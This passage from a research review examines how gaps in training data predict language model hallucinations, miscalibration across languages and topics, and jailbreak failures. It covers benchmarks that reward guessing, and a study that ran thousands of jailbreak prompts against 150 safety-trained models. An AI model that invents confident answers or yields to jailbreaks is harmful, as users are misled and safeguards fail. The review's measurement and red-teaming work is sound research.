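People mostly use models by asking questions, and a model can decline to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to cover both. In their setting, each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of the others, and "I don't know" never counts as an error. With at least 99% probability, a base model, meaning one that has had only pretraining, has an error rate of at least

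s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the data, *w* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, *N* is the number of training examples, and δ is the miscalibration.

For birthdays, *w* is 364. If 20% of the examples are one-offs and there are a billion examples, a perfectly calibrated model's error rate is at least 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0050, or about 19%. This lower bound falls to about 15% with ten million examples and about 8% with one million, because the third term grows as the number of examples shrinks. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can come close to the bound, so with a billion examples the lowest possible error rate is between 19% and 20%.

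Their proof turns writing into a classification test in which half of the statements are true ones from real text and half are random false ones. The model labels a statement as true if it gives it a probability above 1/364. It can correctly label birthdays it has memorized. For a person it has never read about, it can do no better than give each date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold, so it labels the true date as false. Such people account for 20% of the true half, or 10% of the test. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate on this test, which again gives 20%.

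This theory predicts errors about people who never appeared in the training data. A developer can use the number of people who appeared once to estimate how many others are missing, even if the model has memorized the birthday of everyone who appeared once. But testing the model on facts that appeared only once would not measure the errors that the theory predicts.

It is reasonable to assume that base models are calibrated. If a model consistently gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would reduce its training loss, so training tends to remove the error. GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning.

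Later training can therefore take a model below the floor. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that has a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It never makes anything up, but it is badly calibrated as a predictor of text.

### What a count of one-off facts would miss

Kalai and Vempala show that the floor on made-up answers applies separately to each type of fact, so in principle a tester could rank types by the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. Country capitals appear so often that their floor is about zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Details of people's lunches on social media often appear only once. If half of them do, a base model should make up about half of the lunch details it writes.

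References to books and articles don't fit this ranking. Publishers and authors advertise their work, so even an obscure article usually appears on several web pages, and the floor should be low. But made-up references are among the best-known failures of language models, and a court fined some lawyers $5,000 for citing cases that didn't exist. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. This doesn't contradict the theory, because the floor is only a minimum, but a tester who relied on one-offs would have ranked references near the bottom.

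*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested experimentally how one-off facts, calibration and made-up statements are related. The effects were usually in the direction the theory predicts, but their strength varied so much with the model's type and size and with the data that the researchers advise treating the formula as a rough guide.

*Innovation* (2026) derives a different floor that doesn't require calibration. Under similar assumptions about facts, if a model writes statements outside its training data at rate u, its expected rate of made-up facts is at least

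u × (1 − K/U)

where K is the largest possible number of true facts and U is the number of statements missing from the training data. If K is one in 365 of U, a model that goes beyond its training data 10% of the time makes things up at least 9.97% of the time. The formula contains no measure of how thin the training data was. Coverage matters only if it affects how often the model says something new, and developers can change that in post-training.

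### When the question is in another language

It isn't obvious how to count a fact that appears in only one language. Suppose a Kenyan official's birthday appears fifty times in Swahili and never in English. If a model could use everything it learned in Swahili to answer in English, a single count across all languages would be enough. If nothing carried over, the fact would be missing from English, and languages with little text would usually have the highest minimum rates of made-up answers.

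Kandpal and colleagues don't settle this, because they tested BLOOM only in English and counted only English documents, although BLOOM also learned from other languages. The Claude scores cited earlier suggest that much is lost, since the weakest of the three models did about half as well in Yoruba as in English on the same questions. It presumably had the same facts available in both languages, but it may have misread some of the Yoruba questions.

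Missing facts also matter. In Takase and Honda's experiment, extra Japanese training helped much more with questions about Japan than with mathematics. Facts about Japan are often written only in Japanese, so the result may be due as much to the subject as to the language.

All of these figures measure accuracy, so a model that declines to answer in Yoruba gets the same score as one that makes something up. They are evidence that *a* falls in languages with little text, but *g* could rise, fall or stay the same. To find out which, researchers would have to ask the same questions in each language and count false answers separately from admissions of ignorance.

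### How common facts crowd out rare ones

A model can also get a fact wrong because it saw too much of something similar in training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, give the example of a model that was asked for a famous singer in North Korea and named Kim Jong Un. The model linked "North Korea" so strongly to the country's leader that the word "singer" hardly affected the answer.

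They studied this by training models from scratch on artificial statements made of randomly chosen tokens. The statements came in two groups that shared most of their wording but had different answers, and one group was between 2 and 100 times as common as the other. All of the statements were "true" in this small world, so bad data couldn't explain any errors. They measured how often a model gave the common answer to the rare question, relative to how often it gave that answer to the common question. The ratio R followed

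R = α log(P/P₀)

where P is how many times as common the first group was, and α and P₀ are constants. Each tenfold increase in P adds the same amount to R.

The formula can predict more errors on a fact with more training data if that fact's closest rival is much more common. Suppose one fact appears 10 times and its rival 20 times, while another fact appears 1,000 times and its rival 100,000 times. The formula predicts more errors on the second fact, although it appears a hundred times as often as the first. A developer could also make a model worse on a rare fact by adding text about its rival, without removing any text about the fact itself.

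Errors also increased when less of the question distinguished the rare case from the common one, and when the model was larger, across sizes from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. The effect of size seems to conflict with Kandpal and colleagues' finding that larger models were better at rare facts. The two results may both be right, because a larger model can store more facts and still rely more on the common ones when a rare fact is easily confused with a common one. Real text also gives a model more information than random tokens do, which is a reason not to apply the formula directly to commercial models.

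Experiments with more natural questions support the general idea. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then a fact that ruled one out. For example, a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" can't be Einstein, yet a model may choose Einstein because his name appears so often next to that theory in its training data. Across 2,925 questions and eight set-ups of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, the error rate ranged from 2.5% to 37%. In many of the errors, the model gave the right answer when asked about the relevant fact separately, so a count of documents about that fact would have wrongly predicted success.

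*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, September 2026) varied exposure directly. The researchers invented 50 pairs of people who had four facts in common and differed in a fifth, then further trained three existing models on text about them. Within each pair, they varied how often the text linked one of the shared facts to each person. A shared fact shouldn't help to tell the two people apart, but the more often the models had seen it with one person, the more they preferred that person when a question mentioned it. On the study's scale, the effect rose from 0.03 at the lowest exposure to 0.23 at the highest in Qwen2.5, from near zero to 0.06 in Llama 3.2, and from 0.01 to 0.56 in Ministral 3.

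These numbers measure a shift in preference, not a rate of wrong answers, and the training changed only the last four blocks of each model. But only exposure varied, so the results are good evidence that it caused the shift. They are less helpful for prediction, because the strongest response, measured by the slope, was about ten times the weakest, and strong links between a name and a keyword were about as common in correct answers as in wrong ones. Tong and colleagues found a better clue in whether the keywords in a question pulled the model towards different answers. This happened for 19% of keyword pairs when the model was wrong and 14% when it was right, a modest difference.

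### Familiar names and missing facts

A model could avoid many false answers if it had some internal sign of what it doesn't know. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) found such a sign in Google's Gemma 2 models. Some directions in the models' activations respond to names that the model can recall facts about, and others respond to unfamiliar names. Strengthening the "unfamiliar" direction made the chat model decline questions about well-known people and things, while strengthening the "familiar" one made it invent details about unknown ones. The paper found these directions using the base model, which suggests that post-training taught the model to decline by building on a signal already present after pretraining.

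Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a group of features leads the model to say it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress that group. This usually works well, but the suppression depends on the name and not on the particular fact requested. When researchers asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper he didn't write. His name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the default response, although the model couldn't recall a paper he had written.

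If this is how models generally decide when to decline, false answers should be most common at a middling level of coverage. Some invented numbers show how this could happen:

| Subject of the question | Correct (a) | False answers among the rest (g) | False answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown name | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Familiar name, few known facts | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Famous name, well-known fact | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.04 |

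The worst cases of made-up answers would involve people whom many documents mention but few describe in detail. For the most obscure names, the model would mostly admit that it doesn't know. Kandpal and colleagues' method could find the risky names, because it counts both the documents that mention a name and those that mention it together with the answer. The warning sign would be a name that appears in many documents but in few that also contain the answer. Researchers could check this prediction on any model with public training data.

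### Training models to admit ignorance

The main objection to predicting made-up answers from coverage is that developers have so much influence over *g*. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have mostly pushed it in the wrong direction. Popular tests usually give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess might earn a point and can't lose one, so a model scores best by always guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

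*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) tests a simple remedy for made-up answers. The researchers had a model answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. Judging by their scores for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, false answers fell from about 28% of the questions to 9%. Correct answers also fell, from 71% to 61%, so anyone who chose models by accuracy alone would have rejected the remedy.

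They recommend stating in each question the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and declining loses none, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above *t*. With t at 75%, for instance, a wrong answer loses three points. When they stated penalties of three or nine points, all four leading models they tested scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

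AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, is the test that most clearly separates *a* from *g*. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The current version has 3,000 because the firm dropped questions that had become too easy. The test's "hallucination rate" is *g*, the share of false answers among all responses that weren't correct. Those responses also include partial answers and admissions of ignorance.

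In autumn 2026, the rate for leading models ranged from 4% to 59%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page lists 4% for two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Argon and Carbon, and the firm's November report on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gave 59%. The companies' training data probably doesn't differ nearly that much in which facts it covers, given how closely the public datasets agree.

Knowing more doesn't make a model guess less. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, at 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%. This means it gave false answers to 86% of the questions it didn't get right, or about 37% of all questions. Claude Fable 5.2 now has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score of 67 (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of false ones). It therefore gave false answers to about 12% of all questions,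 or roughly 57% of those it didn't get right.

LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, has a hallucination rate of 8%. Even if it answered none of the questions correctly, it would give false answers to at most 8% of them, fewer than the most knowledgeable model on the list. But it is probably much less useful than that model, and a model could get a hallucination rate of zero by declining every question.

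These rates aren't perfectly comparable, because each model's rate is based on a different set of questions. The questions Claude Fable 5.2 misses are presumably the hardest fifth, and many of them may seem easier than they are. But this can't explain a difference within a single model. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% at medium reasoning effort, while the firm's October figure for high effort was 11%, with the same training data in both cases.

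Coverage can still help a developer who is testing one model. If *g* were the same for every topic, false answers would be most common where accuracy was lowest, and Kandpal and colleagues' document counts would be a reasonable way to find those topics. How common they were would depend on the model, because on a topic it knows nothing about, a *g* of 4% means 4 false answers in 100 questions and a *g* of 59% means 59. But if the familiarity signal works as it seems to, *g* varies by topic, and the developer would have to measure it on both obscure and half-familiar names before trusting a ranking of topics by document count.

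## Whether confidence falls where data was thin

A false answer does less harm when the model gives it with low confidence, because the user then has a reason to check it. Thin training data doesn't necessarily worsen calibration. If a model is less accurate in Swahili than in English, but its confidence drops by the same amount, its confidence is still a fair guide to its accuracy. Calibration gets worse when accuracy and confidence fall by different amounts.

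### Expected calibration error

A model is perfectly calibrated if this holds at every confidence level q:

P(correct | confidence = q) = q

The usual measure of how far a model falls short of this is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and compute

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, acc(b) is the share of answers in the bin that are right, and conf(b) is the average confidence across all answers in the bin.

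Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions in each of two languages, always with 80% confidence. All the answers go into one bin, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is the gap between confidence and accuracy.

| | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 80% | 78% | 2 points |
| Language B | 80% | 45% | 35 points |
| Both together | 80% | 61.5% | 18.5 points |

If the developer lowers the model's confidence to 61.5% in both languages, the combined expected calibration error (ECE) drops to zero. But the model is then underconfident by 16.5 points in language A and overconfident by 16.5 points in language B. Because such errors can cancel out in a combined figure, testers need a separate figure for each language.

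ECE also doesn't measure whether a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. If the model gave 45% confidence to every answer in language B, and 45% of them were right, its ECE there would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't help users decide which answers to trust. Researchers measure this with AUC, which here is the chance that a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one.

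### Three measures of confidence

One measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to each token as it writes. On a multiple-choice test, this is the probability of the chosen option. For longer answers, researchers have to combine the probabilities of many tokens. Many companies don't provide token probabilities.

Measuring agreement between repeated answers requires no such access. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and put each one to a model 100 times to count how often the same answer came back. For OpenAI's o1-preview, that frequency roughly matched the share of answers that were right. The drawback is having to ask each question so many times.

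Stated confidence is the easiest measure to collect, since the tester just asks the model for a number, but it is often the least reliable. The models in the SimpleQA tests consistently overstated their confidence. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared measures on the same questions, and in one set of tests stated confidence was 25 to 60 points above token probability and 60 to 78 points above accuracy. The overstatement was worst where token probabilities showed real uncertainty. A model's stated confidence can therefore stay high when its token probabilities fall.

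### Calibration by language

*On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models* (Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues, 2022) trained two older models on English examples of four classification tasks and tested them in other languages. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, the larger model, XLM-R, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 7 points in English, 13 on average in the other languages, and 19 in Swahili.

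Researchers know how much text XLM-R saw in each language, which is rare in this field. Its expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, tended to be higher in languages with less text. The correlation between ECE and the logarithm of a language's share of the text was −0.80 and −0.85 on two of the four tasks, and −0.41 and −0.48 on the other two. But ECE was about as strongly related to how much a language's grammar resembles that of English. XLM-R had also learned the tasks only in English, so thin pretraining data is just one possible cause of the higher error.

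The largest test of newer models is *Beyond the Final Layer*, by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025). They used token probabilities on multiple-choice questions in 15 languages, with models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

| Model | ECE, English | ECE, other languages | AUC, English | AUC, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 4.6 | 23.1 | 80% | 64% |
| DeepSeek | 9.1 | 26.2 | 66% | 57% |
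| Qwen3 | 12.1 | 13.7 | 82% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8 | 21.2 | 78% | 70% |
| Phi | 20.5 | 27.1 | 71% | 57% |
| Aya | 20.7 | 26.8 | 75% | 68% |
| Mistral | 23.9 | 34.2 | 74% | 64% |
| Olmo 3 | 28.7 | 27.2 | 65% | 56% |

Seven of the eight models are better calibrated in English. Outside English, though, Llama 3's calibration barely differs between high- and low-resource languages. Its average ECE was 23.0 in the six low-resource languages and 23.8 in the eight high-resource ones. Chinese raises the high-resource average, with an ECE of 42, but something probably went wrong in that test. Llama 3 answered only 23% of the Chinese questions correctly, and guessing among four options would give 25%. Without Chinese, the high-resource average is 21.3, still within two points of the low-resource average.

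Yoruba shows why ranking languages by their share of the training data fails to predict calibration here. Llama 3 got 27% of answers right in Yoruba, barely better than guessing, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 8, the lowest of any language except English. A model that guesses among four options is perfectly calibrated if it gives each a 25% chance. Aya, a model built for many languages, got 26% right in Yoruba but had an ECE of 30.

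The two models also err in opposite directions. Aya is overconfident in every language. Excluding English, its accuracy was 13 points lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 5 points higher, which implies that its confidence fell by only about 8 points. Llama 3 lost too much confidence. On a second batch of questions across the 15 languages, it was right 43% of the time, but its average confidence was 36%.

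Zhou and colleagues also tested Llama 3 on reading comprehension in more than 100 languages, and here data share did matter. A language's share of Common Crawl had a rank correlation of −0.59 with the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). But the Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. A model that is right 90% of the time with 90% confidence scores 0.09, and one that is right 60% of the time with 60% confidence scores 0.24, although both are perfectly calibrated. The correlation of 0.66 with AUC is more informative, because AUC measures how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. It suggests that this separation is worse in languages with less text.

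Even the direction of the error can change with the test. When Llama 3 wrote out solutions to mathematics problems in Bengali, 18% of its answers were right and its ECE was 66 points, with confidence measured from token probabilities. Underconfidence can account for at most 18 of those points, because confidence can't fall below zero, so at least 48 come from overconfidence. The measure averages over every token in the solution, and most of those are probably easy to predict even when the final answer is wrong.

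Language models' confidence seems to fall only a little outside English. In *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026), models rated how hard texts were to read, and their stated confidence averaged 81% for English texts and 77% for texts in other languages. It rarely went below 7 on a scale of 1 to 9, even for Greek textbooks whose difficulty the models judged poorly.

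*MlingConf* (2024) compared confidence measures in English, Japanese, Chinese, French and Thai. Confidence was most reliable in English for general questions, but in the local language for questions about a particular country or culture.

### Calibration by how well known the subject is

Of the results covered here, confidence varied least in a study of product recommendations. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, asked four large models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to recommend films, local businesses and toys and to state their confidence in each suggestion. Ravikumar then checked the suggestions against a large catalogue, which contained 97% to 99% of the films but only 39% to 51% of the toys. Average confidence stayed between 67% and 86%, so every model was underconfident about films and overconfident about toys.

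The same thing happened within the toys. For customers who preferred less popular items, the share of Mistral Large's suggestions that were in the catalogue fell from 52% to 28%, while its confidence hardly changed. Ravikumar suspects the models were rating how good a suggestion was, not how likely the item was to exist. A real toy could be missing from the catalogue, so these numbers overstate how often the models made things up. Still, a user who relied on the stated confidence would have had no warning of the drop.

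Medical diagnosis gives a similar result. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave models the symptoms of 2,000 patients with known rare diseases. For eight small models, the share of correct first guesses fell from about 40% for the less rare diseases to under 5% for the rarest, and stated confidence stayed far too high. However, the study measured rarity by number of patients rather than number of documents. The drop was much the same when the researchers compared diseases that appear about equally often in text, although they had few such pairs, so some of the difficulty may have nothing to do with training coverage.

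One reason confidence doesn't fall when the model lacks a fact is that confidence depends on the answer the model gives, which the training data may cover much better than the right one. *Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on who directed a film, who performed a song, and where a basketball player was born. It measured confidence by token probability and used Wikipedia to estimate how familiar each answer was. In roughly 40% to 70% of ChatGPT's errors, the wrong answer was more familiar than the right one.

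Among wrong answers about films and songs, confidence rose with the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject of the question and the answer given. The rank correlation was 0.50 and 0.66 for ChatGPT, and between 0.14 and 0.46 for the other models. The correlation disappeared for basketball players, whose names rarely appear in the same article as their birthplaces. Ni and colleagues stress that these are correlations, and that Wikipedia is only a proxy for the models' real training data. But the pattern fits earlier evidence that common facts crowd out rare ones. A tester who found few documents about the right answer would correctly expect errors, but the model could still be confident in its wrong answers.

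*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports a similar result from multiple-choice tests of 22 models. When models chose a very popular option, their accuracy fell sharply but their confidence stayed high.

Models sometimes make confident errors while showing almost no sign of knowing the right answer. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined wrong answers to which models gave at least 95% probability. On PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure subjects, the right answer's first token wasn't among Mistral-7B's 100 most probable in about a third of these cases. On TriviaQA, which covers better-known facts, this happened in fewer than one in twelve.

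Some models make fewer claims about obscure subjects. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compared how much models can recall about well-known and little-known things. GPT-5.4 recalled 39% of the facts about the best-known group and 24% about the least-known, but the share of its statements that were right fell only from 79% to 76%. Thin coverage therefore reduced the completeness of its output more than the reliability. For DeepSeek V3.2, the share of statements that were right fell further, from 63% to 51%.

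### How later training changes calibration

The best evidence that confidence can fall along with accuracy comes from base models. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even on the hard SimpleQA questions, and small models were about as well calibrated as large ones. When a base model doesn't know an obscure fact, it apparently gives many different answers, which lowers its measured confidence.

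One argument is that pretraining corrects miscalibration when the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. Calibration got worse on mathematics when models reasoned step by step, because they couldn't predict which answer the reasoning would lead to.

The theory also assumes that the subject of the test makes up a reasonable share of the pretraining text. The two-language example shows why this matters. If a model has confidence c in answers that are right a share a of the time, the extra loss per question is

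a ln(a/c) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − c))

This comes to 0.0012 for language A and 0.30 for language B. But if language A supplies half of the training text and language B supplies 0.01%, with questions equally common in both, correcting the 2-point error in A lowers the total loss about 20 times as much as correcting the 35-point error in B. Pretraining therefore puts little pressure on a model's calibration to improve where data is thin.

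Later training can undo the calibration that pretraining produced. OpenAI reported this for GPT-4 in 2023, and *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) found the same problem across different models and methods of training on human preferences. Preference training rewards answers that people or automated judges prefer, and it doesn't penalize a model for misjudging probabilities. In one model family that Nakkiran and colleagues compared, the version trained only to imitate good answers stayed fairly well calibrated, but the version that also had preference training did not.

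Imitation can do damage too, especially in languages that the later examples leave out. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, trained three base models on public sets of instructions and tested them on general knowledge in 42 languages. These are the overall ECEs, in points:

| Model | Base model | After Tulu 3 data | After OpenHermes data | OpenHermes with label smoothing |
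|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.1 | 18.5 | 31.7 | 4.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.1 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.3 | 7.3 | 7.1 | 3.2 |

In Yoruba, which wasn't in the instruction data, accuracy stayed the same and confidence rose. This is consistent with Nakkiran and colleagues' theory, which predicts calibration only on text like the training text.

The Gemma row suggests that calibration is very hard to infer from pretraining coverage. The amount of pretraining text in each language is the same in all four columns, yet the ECE ranges from 4 to 32 points. Knowing which languages had little text may help a tester predict where Gemma will be wrong, but the tester still won't know whether Gemma will be confident in those wrong answers.

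Later training can reverse the effect of data coverage on calibration. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) tested whether models' probabilities matched the odds implied by two numbers in a prompt, and counted how often each number appears in a public training set of 3 trillion tokens. When one number was much more common than the other, base models tended to be worse calibrated, and models trained to follow instructions better calibrated.

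### Repairs, and the data they need

The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which divides a model's scores by a constant T before converting them into probabilities. A T above 1 lowers confidence, and developers choose T using questions with known answers. Using a single T for all languages has the same weakness as lowering everything to 61.5% in the two-language example. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, a single T cut Aya's average ECE from 24.4 to 15.4, because Aya is overconfident everywhere. Llama 3's average ECE rose slightly, from 22.4 to 23.4.

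Zhou and colleagues had more success with the model's earlier layers. They applied the model's final output step to the activations at each layer and recorded the probability each layer assigned to the answer the model eventually chose. In English, calibration improved up to the last layer, but in most other languages it was best a few layers earlier, perhaps because later training shapes the last layers mainly for English.

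Averaging the better layers, the same ones for every language, cut Llama 3's ECE to 11.8. Choosing the layers separately for each language reduced it to 6.0, and a further adjustment for each language brought it to 3.1. AUC also rose from 64% to 73% with the separately chosen layers, so the earlier layers contained information about correctness that the last layer had partly lost. But the best results require questions with known answers in every language, about 1,000 per language in this experiment, and these are hardest to get where training text is scarce.

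Some repairs don't need data from the thin area. During later training, label smoothing sets the target for the right token slightly below 100% and spreads the remainder over the other tokens. Huang and colleagues used it only on the instruction data, and it removed most of the added error, as the last column of their table shows. In an earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) warn that it works much less well in some settings. For XLM-R, Ahuja and colleagues combined smoothing with temperature scaling, which cut the average ECE in other languages from 13.3 to 4.9 using only English data. Using examples from each language for the scaling lowered it only to 4.1.

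A classifier trained to recognize right answers from a model's activations in one language may also work in others. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained a small classifier on a model's activations for French questions to predict whether each answer was right. For Qwen3 8B on one set of open questions, its AUC was 82% in French and Spanish, 73% in Polish and 70% in English. Its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 12 points in French to between 20 and 24 in the other three languages. The classifier could still rank answers fairly well, but its probability estimates were off. The experiment covered six languages, none of them low-resource, so it is unclear how well this would work in a low-resource language such as Yoruba.

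Correcting a model's confidence on obscure subjects seems to depend more on having data from the same kind of question. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports that training models to predict their own accuracy raised the correlation between confidence and accuracy from 0.04 to 0.73, but the test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions. Ni and colleagues trained a small network to predict correctness from a model's token probability and the Wikipedia counts for its answer. Its ECE was about 4 points on the kind of question it was trained on and 15 on a different kind, such as songs instead of films. The counts barely affected ECE, and rescaling the probabilities alone did just as well. But the counts raised AUC from 84% to 88%, which is modest but direct evidence that a proxy for training coverage can help identify wrong answers.

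Improving a model's confidence estimates cannot make up for knowledge it lacks. Jiang and colleagues point out that if a model is right in a fraction p of all cases and a doctor accepts its answer in a fraction c of them, at most p/c of the accepted answers can be right. The best of their eight small models correctly diagnosed 4.6% of the rarest diseases. Even if its confidence ranked every case perfectly and the doctor accepted only the 10% of answers it was most confident in, more than half of the accepted diagnoses would be wrong.

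## How well data gaps predict failures compared with other methods

According to Premise 4, training coverage can rank areas that nobody has tested. To be useful, that ranking must also predict failures better than other methods that take no more effort, such as sending the model twenty harmful requests in each language. Whether it does depends partly on how much a model's failures result from its training data.

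### 150 models from 25 data recipes

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the data from the effect of chance. Its base models came from *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a public collection built from 25 "data recipes", each a particular choice of sources and filters for the pretraining text. For each recipe, the collection has three models with a billion parameters, which learned from the same data but started with different random parameters and received the text in a different order.

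Chang and colleagues gave each of the 75 base models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. They sent each model 3,212 jailbreak prompts, repeating every prompt 20 times, and an automated judge labelled each response as a refusal or not. A model's failure rate on a prompt is the share of its coherent responses that aren't refusals, so a coherent but useless answer counts as a failure.

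They then correlated the models' failure rates, prompt by prompt. Suppose model A fails on four prompts 90%, 70%, 30% and 10% of the time, and model B fails on them 80%, 70%, 40% and 10% of the time. Both fail half the time on average, and their correlation is 0.98. A third model with rates of 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% also fails half the time, but its correlation with A is −1. Two models can therefore have the same average failure rate but fail most often on different prompts.

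These are the averages for the real models, with the correlations corrected for the noise from sampling only 20 responses. A "reliable" jailbreak works at least nine times in ten. An attack template is fixed wording into which people can insert any request.

| What two models share | Correlation of failure rates | Reliable jailbreaks that are also reliable on the other model | Leads of 10 to 20 points between attack templates that reverse on the other model |
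|---|---|---|---|
| Data and pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Data only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

Sharing training data makes little difference unless the models also share a pretraining run. A new run on the same data lowered the correlation by 0.173, and also changing the data lowered it by only another 0.032. For every recipe, the correlation was highest for pairs from the same run, lower for pairs from different runs on the same data, and lowest for pairs trained on different data. The most effective of 91 attack templates was the same in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data.

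Models with different data still agree fairly well, because some jailbreaks work on almost every model and some requests are easy for every model to refuse. Chang and colleagues removed these general effects for prompts that combined one of the 91 templates with one of 300 requests. The correlation between models from the same run was still 0.946, but fell to 0.421 between models from different runs on the same data and 0.365 between models with different data.

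They also repeated one pretraining run twice with the same data, data order and starting parameters. The models still came out different, because small unpredictable differences in the chips' arithmetic grew during training. After safety training, the repeated runs correlated with the original and with each other at 0.844 on average, much closer to the figure for separate runs than to 0.984. Even someone who knew all the training data and its order couldn't have predicted exactly which prompts would succeed.

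### How often models fail

The data matters more for a model's average failure rate. Across the 150 models, the recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in that rate, the pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the safety examples for 19%.

The 49% figure is rough, with a 95% interval from 12% to 70%. When Chang and colleagues used a different judge, the recipe's share fell to 23% and the pretraining run's rose to 49%. The recipe also explained only 12% of the variance in how often models answered harmless requests, many of which resembled harmful ones, so the data would have been of little use to a developer trying to predict wrong refusals.

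The figure describes how much the recipes differed when six models from each were tested, not how well coverage predicts failure. To forecast the failure rate of a new recipe, a developer would need to know which property of the text causes the difference. No measurement of the text, including coverage, could explain more of the variance than the recipes do.

Failure rates also varied about a tenth as much between training recipes as between prompts. The recipes' average failure rates had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, while failure rates on different prompts had a standard deviation of about 35 points in the twelve models that Chang and colleagues studied most closely.

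If a developer tests only one model from each of two recipes, comparing their failure rates gives the right order 77% of the time, judged against the average of all six models per recipe. That figure is slightly inflated because the average includes the tested model. General accuracy is a weaker guide. Recipes whose models scored higher on ten standard tests tended to have lower failure rates, with a rank correlation of −0.48, which corresponds to the right order in about two pairs out of three. The correlation of −0.70 that Atil and colleagues found was across languages as well as models.

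On this evidence, a developer could use the training data to estimate roughly how often a model will fail, but not to choose which prompts to test it on. Premise 4 requires predictions about a language or a subject, which is much broader than a prompt but much narrower than a model's whole behaviour.

### What the recipes leave out

The recipes are a poor test of that middle level. Most of them differ in which web pages they draw on and how strictly they filter them. None leaves out a language. Four leave out a type of text from Dolma 1.7, a large public dataset, and these are their average failure rates according to the judge:

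| Recipe | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Dolma 1.7, complete | 54.5% |
| Without code | 53.6% |
| Without code and mathematics | 51.9% |
| Without Reddit | 53.8% |
| Without Flan, a set of instruction tasks | 50.8% |

All four gaps were associated with slightly fewer failures. The largest difference is 3.7 points, and variation between runs alone would give the difference between two recipes a standard error of about 2.5 points, so these differences could easily be due to chance. But the failure rates are averages over all the jailbreak prompts, so they don't show whether a model trained without code fails more often on requests about code, as the claim about data gaps predicts. Chang and colleagues have released their safety-trained models, so other researchers could check this by sorting the harmful requests by subject.

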